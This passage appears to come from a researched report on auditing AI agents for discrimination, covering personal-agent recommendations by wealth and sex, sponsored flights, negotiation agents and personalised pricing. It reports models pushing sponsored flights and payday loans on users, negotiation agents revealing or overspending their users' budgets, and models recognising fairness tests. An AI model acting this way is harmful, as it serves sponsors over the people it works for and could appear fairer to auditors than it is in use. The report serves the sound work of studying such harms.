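| Kline and colleagues, contacts | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 |
| Invented wheelchair audit | 54% | 52% | 2 points | 0.96 |
| Two-district example | 84% | 66% | 18 points | 0.79 |

The ratio is a crude measure. The large US employers pass comfortably, even though their gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If an agent approves 99% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is 0.97, but the agent refuses the second group four times as often. The ratio is also unstable when the numbers are small. If an agent selects five out of ten people from one group and four out of ten from another, the ratio is 0.8, and one more refusal in the second group lowers it to 0.6. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes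 a hiring study in which the ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers swapped names and pronouns instead.

A ratio below 0.8 has never been enough to prove that an employer broke the law, since the employer could show that its procedure was job-related and consistent with business necessity. A ratio above 0.8 does not make a procedure lawful either, because an employer that rejects even one applicant because of race has discriminated against that person.

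The rule is also losing its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* gives the vote as 2–1 and notes that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 without altering how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. Auditors will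 probably keep calculating the ratio because it is simple and well known in the field.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

Approval rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. Suppose that the letting company's agent flags applicants who it predicts will miss rent, and the company refuses everyone with a flag. Four quantities describe how this works out for a group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who would miss rent.
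- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would miss rent.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who would miss rent that the agent fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable tenants that the agent wrongly flags.

These are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In another invented example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and the agent has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both. In group C, 500 applicants would miss rent, and the agent flags 400 of them. Those 400 make up 80% of its flags, so it must also have flagged 100 of the 500 reliable tenants, or 20%. In group D, 250 applicants would miss rent. The agent flags 200 of them and 50 of the 750 reliable tenants, or about 6.7%.

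The agent is fair by two reasonable standards. Its flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups (equal PPV), and it catches the same share of people who would miss rent (equal FNR). But the company turns away reliable tenants from group C three times as often as reliable tenants from the other group. As long as the base rates differ and the agent wrongly flags some reliable tenants, equalizing the false positive rates would make the PPV or FNR unequal.

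Computer scientists have names for some of these standards, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for hiring. Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity requires only that qualified people in every group have the same chance of selection. The letting agent fails both, since 80% of reliable tenants in group C get through, compared with about 93% in group D.

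For Ruth, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures how often the agent flags people who would have paid. The landlord has more reason to care how often a flag is correct. Both concerns are legitimate, but a firm can often find some measure on which its agent looks fair, so a claim of fairness means little unless the firm names the measure. The base rates may also be wrong, because the company has rent records only for the people it accepted.

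Measures meant for the same purpose can give conflicting results. Yashwant and colleagues applied nine such measures to a system that ranked 100 invented candidates. Scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but measures of rank stability and ranking quality produced borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral versions of the résumés, which contained no demographic signal.

### When the test affects the result

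Some audits of language models have found that the models favour minority applicants, and others that they penalise them. The form of the question might explain the disagreement. In an earlier benchmark about charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They preregistered their main test before collecting the data, so they could not pick the most striking of many results afterwards.

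They took 12 applications in each field, put each under 40 names and sent 40,726 requests to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applications with ties allowed. The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant demographic difference after correction for the number of tests. Without a correction, 36 tests at the 5% level would produce nearly two false alarms on average. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted applicants with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names (95% interval from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more). The 2.1-point gap among human employers is well outside that range.

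When the four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties gave no information about whether race affected the rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran got their ranking results from disguised sets instead, in which the applications differed in quality and each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position.

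When asked afterwards what a request had been for, the models described 89% of the sets with identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised sets. When the question was multiple choice and listed a fairness test among the answers, they picked it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also picked it for 74% of similar sets with no racial difference in them, so seeing the option listed was prompting them to choose it. A model that recognises an audit might behave better than usual during it, but this study can't show whether that happened, because it can't separate the effect of recognition from the effect of identical applications.

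The order of the list mattered about as much as any demographic difference. Being first moved an applicant up by 0.11 places on average. That is 0.094 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread in the rankings), compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that order matters more, so the paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. Other studies have also found order effects. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that presentation order significantly altered which of two résumés a model chose, while names had little or no effect. A Manhattan Institute report (2026) found that most models were considerably more likely to choose the candidate listed first.

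An auditor can control for the order in which applicants are listed by running every comparison in both orders, but a firm that uses an agent may not think to do this. If the firm's software lists applicants alphabetically, an agent that favours those listed first will favour people whose surnames come early in the alphabet, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

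An audit that finds no disparity should also show that it could have detected one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another study of résumé screening, reports that researchers rarely check this. Vohra and Ravikiran did, by adding artificial disparities to their triage rankings and testing whether their analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. For hiring, extra data let them rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the largest in the charity benchmark, but they could not rule out one that large for lending or triage.

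Their most useful lesson may come from their own mistake, which shows that even experienced auditors can break the pairing without noticing. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, applications with Black names scored about 0.4 points lower on the five-point scale than those with White names, but the schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the new wording made almost no difference.

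### What is harder with agents

Vohra and Ravikiran tested single decisions. An agent that searches, remembers and acts is harder to audit, mainly because it is harder to keep everything the same except the trait being tested.

An agent may respond differently to the same enquiry each time. Suppose that it offers a viewing in 71% of runs for enquiries without the wheelchair and 69% for those with it, and that each run is independent. Among 1,000 pairs, about 220 would then favour only the first version and 200 only the second. The gap is still 2 points, as in the earlier example, but McNemar's statistic is now only 0.9 because random variation obscures the difference. The auditor would need more than 4,000 pairs to reach 3.84. Turning down the model's randomness setting helps, but it does not guarantee identical answers, and it makes the test less like real use. A sensible first step is to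 run the same version twice and measure how often the agent's answers differ.

When an agent works in many steps, the cause of a difference in results is harder to find. If Ruth's agent finds four flats for her and five for someone else, the difference might come from the search terms, the sites or the final selection. The auditor needs a record of every step, and can then hold one step constant to examine the next, as Gharat and colleagues did when they supplied equal numbers of men and women for re-ranking. Holding a step constant removes any bias from that step, so the auditor also needs complete runs to measure the total bias.

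Websites change between runs. If the agent searches for one tenant at nine and for the other at noon, a flat may be let in between. To avoid this, the auditor can run both versions of the test at the same time or use a saved copy of the site. A saved copy gives the auditor more control, but it can't show how a live site responds to a visitor who appears to be disabled or foreign.

An agent's memory can carry information from one half of a pair to the other. Using a new account for every run guards against this, but real users have old accounts. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, some biases grew over dozens of exchanges, and an audit that started each run with an empty memory would have missed them. A better design gives two accounts the same invented history apart from the signal, though a history that looks harmless may still contain other clues to who the user is.

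Finally, audit results go out of date, because a developer can replace the model inside an agent overnight. Human employers are fairly consistent over time, and Kline and colleagues found a gap against Black applicants in 12 of the 13 months of their experiment. An audit of an agent should therefore record the model's version as well as the firm's instructions.

### Names and invented people

Most audits signal race through names. This is convenient, but some employers may not notice a name or connect it with a race, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black name. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested possible names in a street survey and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were statistically distinctive but that people did not recognise as Black.

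Names may also suggest social class. If an agent rates Lakisha lower because it associates her name with poverty, the audit can't separate the effect of class from that of race. The evidence from human employers is fairly reassuring. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it, and Kline and colleagues could not detect differences between names of the same race and sex. But models may have picked up other associations from text, and Vohra and Ravikiran say that their design can't separate race from class either. A model that ignores names may still react to dialect, as in the experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, and a name can't show that Ruth uses a wheelchair.

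The choice of invented applicants can also change the measured gap. In the 2004 experiment, the racial gap was 2.3 points among weaker résumés and 4.1 among stronger ones, because a better résumé helped White applicants much more. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 applications per field, and running them thousands of times gives a precise result for those 12 but much less information about other applicants.

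Language models can now write thousands of résumés cheaply, but a model asked to change only the applicant's background may also make the experience sound slightly better or worse. Auditors would then mistake the effect of the wording for discrimination. To avoid this, Yashwant and colleagues write a neutral résumé first and add the signal of the applicant's background separately. They also recommend scoring the résumés with a model from a different family than the one that wrote them, since a model may give higher scores to text in its own style.

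Discrimination is harder to measure in personal agents because they read a user's whole inbox. If an auditor changes only the user's name, emails from her church and her sister still suggest the same background, and the agent may rely on them more than on the name. If the auditor changes those emails too, the two inboxes differ in many ways, and the agent might reasonably respond to some of them. For example, having a sister abroad is a good reason to suggest a flat near the airport. Statistical tests cannot determine which differences are part of belonging to a group and which are separate facts about the person, so the auditor has to decide.

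## Does a person's own agent serve everyone equally?

Personal agents recommend different things to richer and poorer users who make identical requests, and the poorer user isn't always the one who loses money. Language models also suggest lower salary targets to women than to men, and people whose agents run on weaker models get worse deals. Most of the evidence comes from tests with invented users.

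### The same request from rich and poor users

Priyanshu and colleagues invented their users to avoid the problem of comparing real inboxes. Each persona has five traits (finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood), and each trait has two levels. The possible combinations give 32 personas, all named Alex. Each of the 16 wealthy personas has a poor counterpart who differs only in finances.

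In each of about 325,000 trials, an agent received a short request such as "Find me a flight", searched a fixed list of 200 options and recommended five. The lists covered flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance in Colorado ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science. Every persona had the same options at the same prices. In the main version of the test, the agent could look up the persona's traits with a tool but didn't have to. Eleven of the 13 models looked up the persona's finances in at least 93% of trials.

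The study's measure is

gap = average price recommended to wealthy personas − average price recommended to poor personas

The averages cover all five recommendations and four kinds of request: an open one, one for the cheapest option, one for the best quality, and one with a price limit. These are the gaps for six of the models, in dollars (per month for insurance):

| Model | Insurance, full profile | Flights, full profile | Flights, finances hidden | Flights, job hidden | Flights, two emails | Flights, all ten emails |
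|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 284 | 198 | 4 | 224 | 248 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 217 | 177 | 17 | 197 | 175 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 191 | 107 | −11 | 117 | 68 | 23 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 133 | 141 | 10 | 170 | 80 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 122 | 92 | −1 | 123 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56 | 13 | −2 | 25 | 13 | 5 |

With the full profile, eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy personas in every market where their results were reliable. Some Gemini models invented so many options that the researchers dropped five of the 39 combinations of model and market. To test whether chance could explain the gaps, Priyanshu and colleagues compared the 16 pairs of twins. If wealth made no difference, each pair's price difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. They calculated the average difference under all 65,536 possible combinations of signs and checked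 how often it was as large as the real one. The gaps remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

Most of the gap came from agents recommending more expensive options to wealthy personas. The average recommended fare was $85 higher for wealthy personas and $51 lower for poor ones than when the agent knew nothing about the user. For insurance, the figures were $172 higher and $14 lower, though the $14 difference could be due to chance.

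More capable models were not reliably fairer, since Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of trials, but its gap in flight prices was only $13, so an agent can read about a user's money without acting on it.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

When personas asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to the wealthy ones and $128 to the poor ones. An agent that recommended the five cheapest flights would give everyone the same list, though its average would still be above the lowest fare of $91 because the averages cover five flights.

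When rich and poor users asked for the cheapest fare, the gap between them was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 mostly followed this request, although it treated rich and poor users very differently in general. The study's most alarming result therefore comes largely from one model from 2025. A $20 gap is still hard to justify when both users asked for the same thing, and the agents seldom mentioned that a cheaper flight was available.

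Setting a price limit narrowed the gap more than asking for the "cheapest" flight. When personas asked for a flight under $200, the gap fell close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may interpret "cheapest" relative to what it believes the user can afford, whereas it can't interpret a specific number that way.

### Emails and hidden information

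In another version of the test, the agent had no profile to look up and relied on the persona's inbox. Each inbox held ten emails, two about each trait, and the subject lines were the same for everyone. An email about an annual tax filing mentioned $847,000 in capital gains if the persona was wealthy and an income of $31,400 if the persona was poor. When the agent could see only the subject lines, none of the 13 models had a gap that was clearly different from zero.

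Some gaps were larger when the agents could open just two emails than when they had the full profile. For Claude Opus 4.8, the flight gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with all ten. The likely reason is that the agents opened the financial emails first. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both of the financial ones in 97% of trials, so it saw nothing else that could have reduced their influence. A fifth of the messages in these inboxes were about finances, and some gave exact sums. A real inbox has thousands of messages, and an agent's view of the user's wealth will probably depend on what it searches for.

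Priyanshu and colleagues also hid one trait at a time. Hiding the job raised the flight gap in 12 of the 13 models, perhaps because the agents then gave more weight to the finances. For GPT-5.5, hiding the job also raised the insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The paper's text also gives the higher figure as $151, but its table has $171. Hiding the finances brought the flight gap close to zero in every model.

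Users may not be able to solve the problem by hiding their bank details. The experiment's 32 personas combine the traits in every possible way, so an executive is as likely to be poor as rich. Once the agent can't see the finances, nothing else reveals them, so the gap between wealthy and poor personas has to be near zero. In real life, people with senior jobs or homes in expensive neighbourhoods usually have more money. An agent that used jobs and neighbourhoods as proxies for wealth would still treat rich and poor users differently, and this part of the experiment could not detect it.

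### Who is worse off

The more expensive options were generally better, and richer users might well prefer them. The wealthy personas' flights had fewer stops and better seats, and their insurance had lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes). For doctoral programmes, the agents tended to recommend higher-ranked departments to wealthy personas and fully funded places to poor ones, which could be sensible advice or could close off a career. Because the study measured prices and not user satisfaction, it can show that an agent served its user badly only when the user asked for the cheapest option.

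The harm to poorer users is harder to measure in dollars. A wealthy traveller who overpays by $200 loses only that amount, but a poor user with a chronic illness who gets an insurance plan with limited cover might lose far more. The experiment did not track whether this happened.

The study also gives no direct evidence of discrimination by race or sex. It varied neither, and all the personas shared the same name, so an agent could not react to differences in names. But where wealth and race are correlated, the gap would also produce a racial difference. If 30% of one group and 10% of another were wealthy (invented figures), a gap of $284 a month would make the average insurance recommendation about $57 a month more expensive for the first group (0.2 × $284). Members of the second group would more often end up with less cover.

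### When the agent has a sponsor

The agents in these tests had no commercial incentive. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) added one in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* They had 23 models act as a booking site's travel assistant, and encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored one and a similar one at roughly half the price. Details such as occupation suggested whether the user was privileged or disadvantaged.

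Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of privileged users and 48.6% of disadvantaged ones. The difference was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper's figures for Gemini 3 Pro are inconsistent, but all show a large difference. Letting the models reason before answering widened the difference, mainly because they recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users more often.

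To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, and fitted this equation:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Log-odds express a probability so that separate influences can be added together. Here α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is the weight it gives to the user's extra cost, and γ is the weight it gives to the site's commission. Dividing by wealth makes the same extra cost count for less when the user is rich. If the sponsored flight costs $750 more, the term that β multiplies is −1.5 for a user with $500 and about −0.004 for one with $200,000. The user's cost affected most models' recommendations, while the commission had a consistent effect on fewer models.

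In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to privileged users, although only three of the differences were individually significant. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate at which GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight from 10–15% to about 90%. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed that rate by at most 7 percentage points.

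The models mostly did not recommend the more expensive sponsored ticket to the users who could least afford it, but they still did so 21% of the time when the user had only enough money for the cheaper one. Unlike the wealthy personas, who got better seats, a rich user here pays about twice as much for a comparable flight, and the difference goes to the airline and the booking site.

Maier and colleagues found that open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials, but in only 1.0% when the user also asked for a neutral table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable one. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without the table lowered the rate to 2.4%, so most of the drop did not require the table, although the paper's title attributes it to the table. To add either instruction, a user has to know that the model may favor sponsored flights.

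The worst results for poor users came from another test, in which Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. When the user described serious money troubles, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders, but every other model tested did so more than 60% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, the open models promoted payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials and the OpenAI models in all 200. They counted any mention of the lenders, so some of these replies may have been warnings. They estimate that such errors are rare, but they checked only 30 replies. Richer users are unlikely to ask for this kind of help, so the harm falls on people who are already in difficulty.

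The models gave single answers based on options listed in the prompt, and did not search for flights or pay for anything. An agent that could complete the purchase would give the user less chance to notice the price.

### Salary advice for women and men

Sex, unlike wealth, is a protected characteristic, and the evidence that women and men get unequal advice is fairly strong. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked language models for help negotiating a job offer. The candidates had the same qualifications, experience and occupation, and differed only in sex.

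In the first of their two experiments, with 6,000 open-ended requests that stated the candidate's sex, the recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average. The second used 80,000 requests to four models and signalled sex only through first names and pronouns. Every model recommended more to men, but the size of the difference varied enormously:

- With Llama 3.3 70B, the smallest, it was $1,594.
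- With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest, it was $15,915.

The average across the four models was $5,820. Born and colleagues rightly treat it as less informative than the separate results, because it depends on which models were tested.

The models also advised women and men to ask for different things. Born and colleagues had them rank 25 terms of employment by importance. Remote work, parental leave and flexible hours ranked higher for women, while company shares, help with relocation and severance pay ranked higher for men, although no prompt mentioned children or a wish to work from home. They then asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of breadwinner or carer. These ratings had a correlation of 0.71 in absolute value with the models' rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, so the models largely reproduced a familiar stereotype.

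Setting lower salary targets for women because they earn less on average would be statistical discrimination of the kind that Phelps and Arrow described, even if the targets were defended as realistic. A woman who asks for less will probably get less, and her salary then becomes part of the evidence that women earn less. With raises of 3% a year, a starting salary that is $5,000 too low costs her about $57,000 over ten years.

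The advice about other terms is harder to judge and to notice. Many women (and men) want flexible hours and would welcome the suggestion. But an agent is less likely to mention parental leave to a man in the same position, or shares to a woman, and neither knows what the other was told.

The experiments tested advice, not actual negotiations, so they can't show how much pay people would lose. All the names in the second experiment were typical of White Americans, so that experiment gives no evidence about race.

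### Agents of unequal strength

An agent that ignores who its user is can still serve that user badly if the other side has a better agent. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over cars, electronics and property. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its user's budget, and the seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost. They exchanged offers for up to 30 rounds, and each model played both roles against every model, including itself.

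To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared mismatched pairs of agents with a pair in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the test. They used only the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 1 to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker agent received about 7 to 14% less. The sellers' percentage loss of profit would be larger, because these figures measure revenue.

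A weak agent therefore cost sellers more than buyers, which is mildly good for shoppers. But ordinary people also sell things, such as used cars, and a job applicant negotiating pay is more like a seller than a buyer.

Buyers' agents also bargained harder when the user's budget was small, and the average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points across budgets. With large budgets, several models accepted the first price within the limit, and some revealed the budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. With small budgets, the risk was that the agent would spend money its user didn't have. A summary of the study by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded a high budget but exceeded a low one in 20.2% of cases. For somebody close to an overdraft, overspending could easily matter more than a missed discount.

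These models are now old, and GPT-3.5 was a very weak opponent even in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a more realistic test because it used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets without consulting them. In two markets, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest, instead.

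For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. These differences are around 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. In one case the two models sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer, Opus for $65 and Haiku for $38. The prices come only from deals that the agents chose to make, so the estimates may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities. Anthropic sells both models, so it also has some interest in showing that the stronger one is worth having.

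The people with Haiku hardly noticed that they were getting worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of individual deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus market and 11 the Haiku one. This split could easily be chance, though with so few people the test would also miss a moderate preference. If customers can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to switch, and competition won't do much to improve weak agents.

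A more capable model does not always negotiate better, however. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated a buyer and a supplier bargaining over quantities and payment. Changing which company's model acted as the seller shifted the division of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as switching between a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Alibaba's highly capable Qwen flagship was the weakest seller against other companies' models. The division depended most on how patient the agent was instructed to be. A consumer who pays for the most expensive model could still lose to an opponent whose agent has better settings.

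### Skill at giving instructions

If instructions matter this much, people who are good at writing them will get better deals. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested this in an experimental marketplace. According to Imas, participants wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who negotiated directly.

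In a study whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), outcomes varied at least as much when AI agents bargained for people as when people bargained for themselves. The outcomes were related to the gender and personality of whoever wrote the instructions, even though the agents had no access to this information. Some of the patterns were the reverse of those between human negotiators, so a group that does badly in person may do well through an agent. The economists call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggest that it could be a new source of inequality.

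Project Deal seems to contradict this, since people who asked their agents to bargain aggressively did no better than people who asked them to be friendly. The way the agents got their instructions may explain the difference. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person for a few minutes and the agent's instructions were based on that interview, so nobody had to be good at writing them. If that is the reason, an agent that asks its user the right questions would remove some of the disadvantage. But the two experiments differ in other ways too, and Anthropic notes the tension without resolving it.

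### Is a cheap agent better than none?

The main argument for personal agents is that a cheap one could give people who aren't rich some of the help that rich people already get from accountants, brokers and friends who know what a job should pay. Born and colleagues acknowledge this promise even though they found the advice unequal. On this view, a weak agent should be compared with having no agent, the realistic alternative for many people, rather than with a strong agent.

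The figures from Zhu and colleagues partly support this. Against a strong seller, GPT-3.5 got its user an average of 3.0% off the retail price, and DeepSeek-R1 got 6.1%. On a car with a list price of $20,000, the user with the weak agent would save about $600 and the user with the strong agent about $1,200. Both would be better off than if they had paid the list price, but the user with the weak agent would now be about $600 behind the other. Salary advice can work in the same way. If a man and a woman would both have accepted an offer of $100,000, and their agents persuade him to ask for $115,000 and her to ask for $110,000, both may gain while a gap opens between them.

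How reassuring this is depends on the task. When an agent explains an insurer's letter or finds a benefit its user didn't know about, the help is just as useful if a neighbour has a better agent. Bargaining is different because one side's gain is the other's loss. If most buyers get strong agents, sellers may raise their list prices to leave room for discounts, and people with a weak agent or none would then pay more than they do today. None of these experiments tested whether this would happen.

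Cheap agents may also come with conditions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that advertisements can appear below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. These are labelled and separate from the answer, so they are much less worrying than the hidden sponsorship that Wu and colleagues tested. But a company has to fund free agents somehow, and commission on their recommendations is an obvious source of money. Running a model with less reasoning also saves money, but it led to worse choices in the CAVEAT shopping tests.

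The case for cheap agents is therefore strongest when nobody earns money from the answer, and weakest when a person in debt asks a sponsored assistant where to borrow. That person has the most to gain from free expert help, yet most of the tested models recommended a payday loan in that situation.

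## Do sellers charge by who the buyer is, and can buying agents prevent it?

Companies sell software that can use data about individual shoppers to set prices, but there is little public evidence of how many shops use it that way or how much more anyone pays as a result. A personal agent can keep some of that data from the shop, but it can't withhold much when its user applies for a loan, an insurance policy or a job.

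### From data to a price

A seller that personalises its prices first collects data about a shopper, such as location and past purchases. It uses the data to estimate the shopper's willingness to pay, which is the most that the shopper would give for the product, and then decides what price or discount to show. In practice the estimate may be a chance of buying at each possible price, and the seller looks for the price with the highest

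expected profit = (price − cost) × chance of buying at that price

Suppose a shop pays $10 for a baby thermometer and can sell it for $20 or $30. In this invented example, shoppers who look like rushed new parents buy it 90% of the time at $20 and 70% at $30. Other shoppers buy it 60% of the time at $20 and 20% at $30. The shop expects to make $9 from each shopper who looks like a rushed parent at $20 and $14 at $30, so it shows them the $30 price. It expects to make $6 from each other shopper at $20 and $4 at $30, so it shows them the $20 price.

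The shop could also advertise the thermometer to everyone at $30 and send a $10 coupon to all shoppers except the rushed parents. Everyone would pay the same as before, but the price difference would look like a discount for the other shoppers rather than a surcharge for the parents.

### What the FTC found

The best description of these tools is the *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study* by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), the main US consumer protection agency. The FTC ordered companies that supply pricing tools and advice to hand over documents. The early findings cover six of these companies, including Mastercard, McKinsey and the software company PROS. Some tools set prices for a whole group of stores, while others respond to one person in real time. They can use a shopper's location, demographics, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket.

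The FTC's staff gave examples of what the tools could do. A pharmacy could leave its regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway. A shop could show more expensive thermometers on the first page to someone it believes is a new parent. Two of the examples are closely related to protected characteristics. A cosmetics company could aim promotions at particular skin tones, and a tool could use sales of goods such as halal meat to set prices for a group of stores. A higher price for halal meat would mostly affect Muslims, even if the shop knew nothing about individual customers.

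All these examples are hypothetical, because the FTC has to protect the companies' trade secrets. In the FTC's announcement, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said retailers "frequently" use personal information to set targeted prices. The published findings don't show how often this happens or how much prices differ. The suppliers had at least 250 clients, but some suppliers denied that their tools were for setting individual prices. The FTC staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law.

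Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against publishing. In his dissent, Ferguson (2025) argued that the staff should first finish the work, particularly on how the tools affect prices. Ferguson now chairs the agency, which in October 2026 ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices. According to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), they include Delta, JetBlue, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, and the orders are an inquiry, not a finding of wrongdoing. Because the orders go to the sellers themselves, they may produce the evidence on actual prices that the earlier study lacked.

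### Dynamic prices, random tests and location

Under dynamic pricing, prices change with time or demand, as when a fare rises because the plane is filling up, but everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. If Ruth sees a fare of $310 at nine o'clock and a colleague sees $280 at noon, they can't tell from the difference whether prices are personalised. To find out, they would have to compare fares at the same moment, more than once.

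Two buyers may see different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with who they are. In late 2025, Consumer Reports had volunteers check the same groceries on Instacart at the same time, and many of them saw different prices. Instacart said it was running random price tests that used no personal data. Random pricing makes some customers pay more than others, but it doesn't single out any group. However, a seller can use the test results to learn how different customers respond to price, which it needs to know to personalise prices later.

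Location is better documented. In 2012 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the website of Staples, an office supplies chain, varied its prices by where it thought the visitor was and how close competing stores were. An invented example shows how such a rule can burden a protected group. Say that an online shop charges $100 in areas where a competitor has a store and $110 elsewhere, and that 70% of group A but only 30% of group B live near a competitor. The average prices are then:

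group A: 0.7 × $100 + 0.3 × $110 = $103

group B: 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $110 = $107

People in group B pay $4 more on average because fewer competitors have opened stores near them, even though the shop doesn't know anyone's race and charges neighbours the same price. The shop could truthfully say it is only responding to competition.

### The lawsuit against Delta

On 1 December 2026, eight passengers filed a proposed class action against Delta Air Lines in a federal court in Georgia. They allege that Delta builds profiles of people who visit its website or use its app, and adds data from credit agencies and demographic details from public records. According to TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026), they claim that Delta feeds these profiles into AI systems run by two co-defendants, Fetcherr and Sabre, to decide which fares each person sees.

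Delta denies this, saying in a statement quoted in WSB-TV's *New lawsuit filed against Delta Air Lines alleging use of AI* (2026) that it has never used personal data to target customers with individual prices, is not testing this and has no plans to do it. In 2025 it told three senators that Fetcherr's software analyses market data to help Delta's human fare analysts, and that fares depend on demand, competition and how early people book.

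The passengers' complaint cites Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, who told investors that Fetcherr's technology would let the airline quote a fare for a particular flight and time "to you, the individual". A letter from US senators about surveillance pricing (Warner, Hawley and colleagues, 2025) quotes Fetcherr's description of pricing that takes account of a customer's past purchases and "customer lifetime value". These statements are good reasons to investigate, but they describe what the companies hoped to do and don't show that any passenger paid more because of a profile. In a letter to Delta published by Rep. Chuy García's office (2025), members of Congress complained that the airline's reply to the three senators had answered none of their substantive questions.

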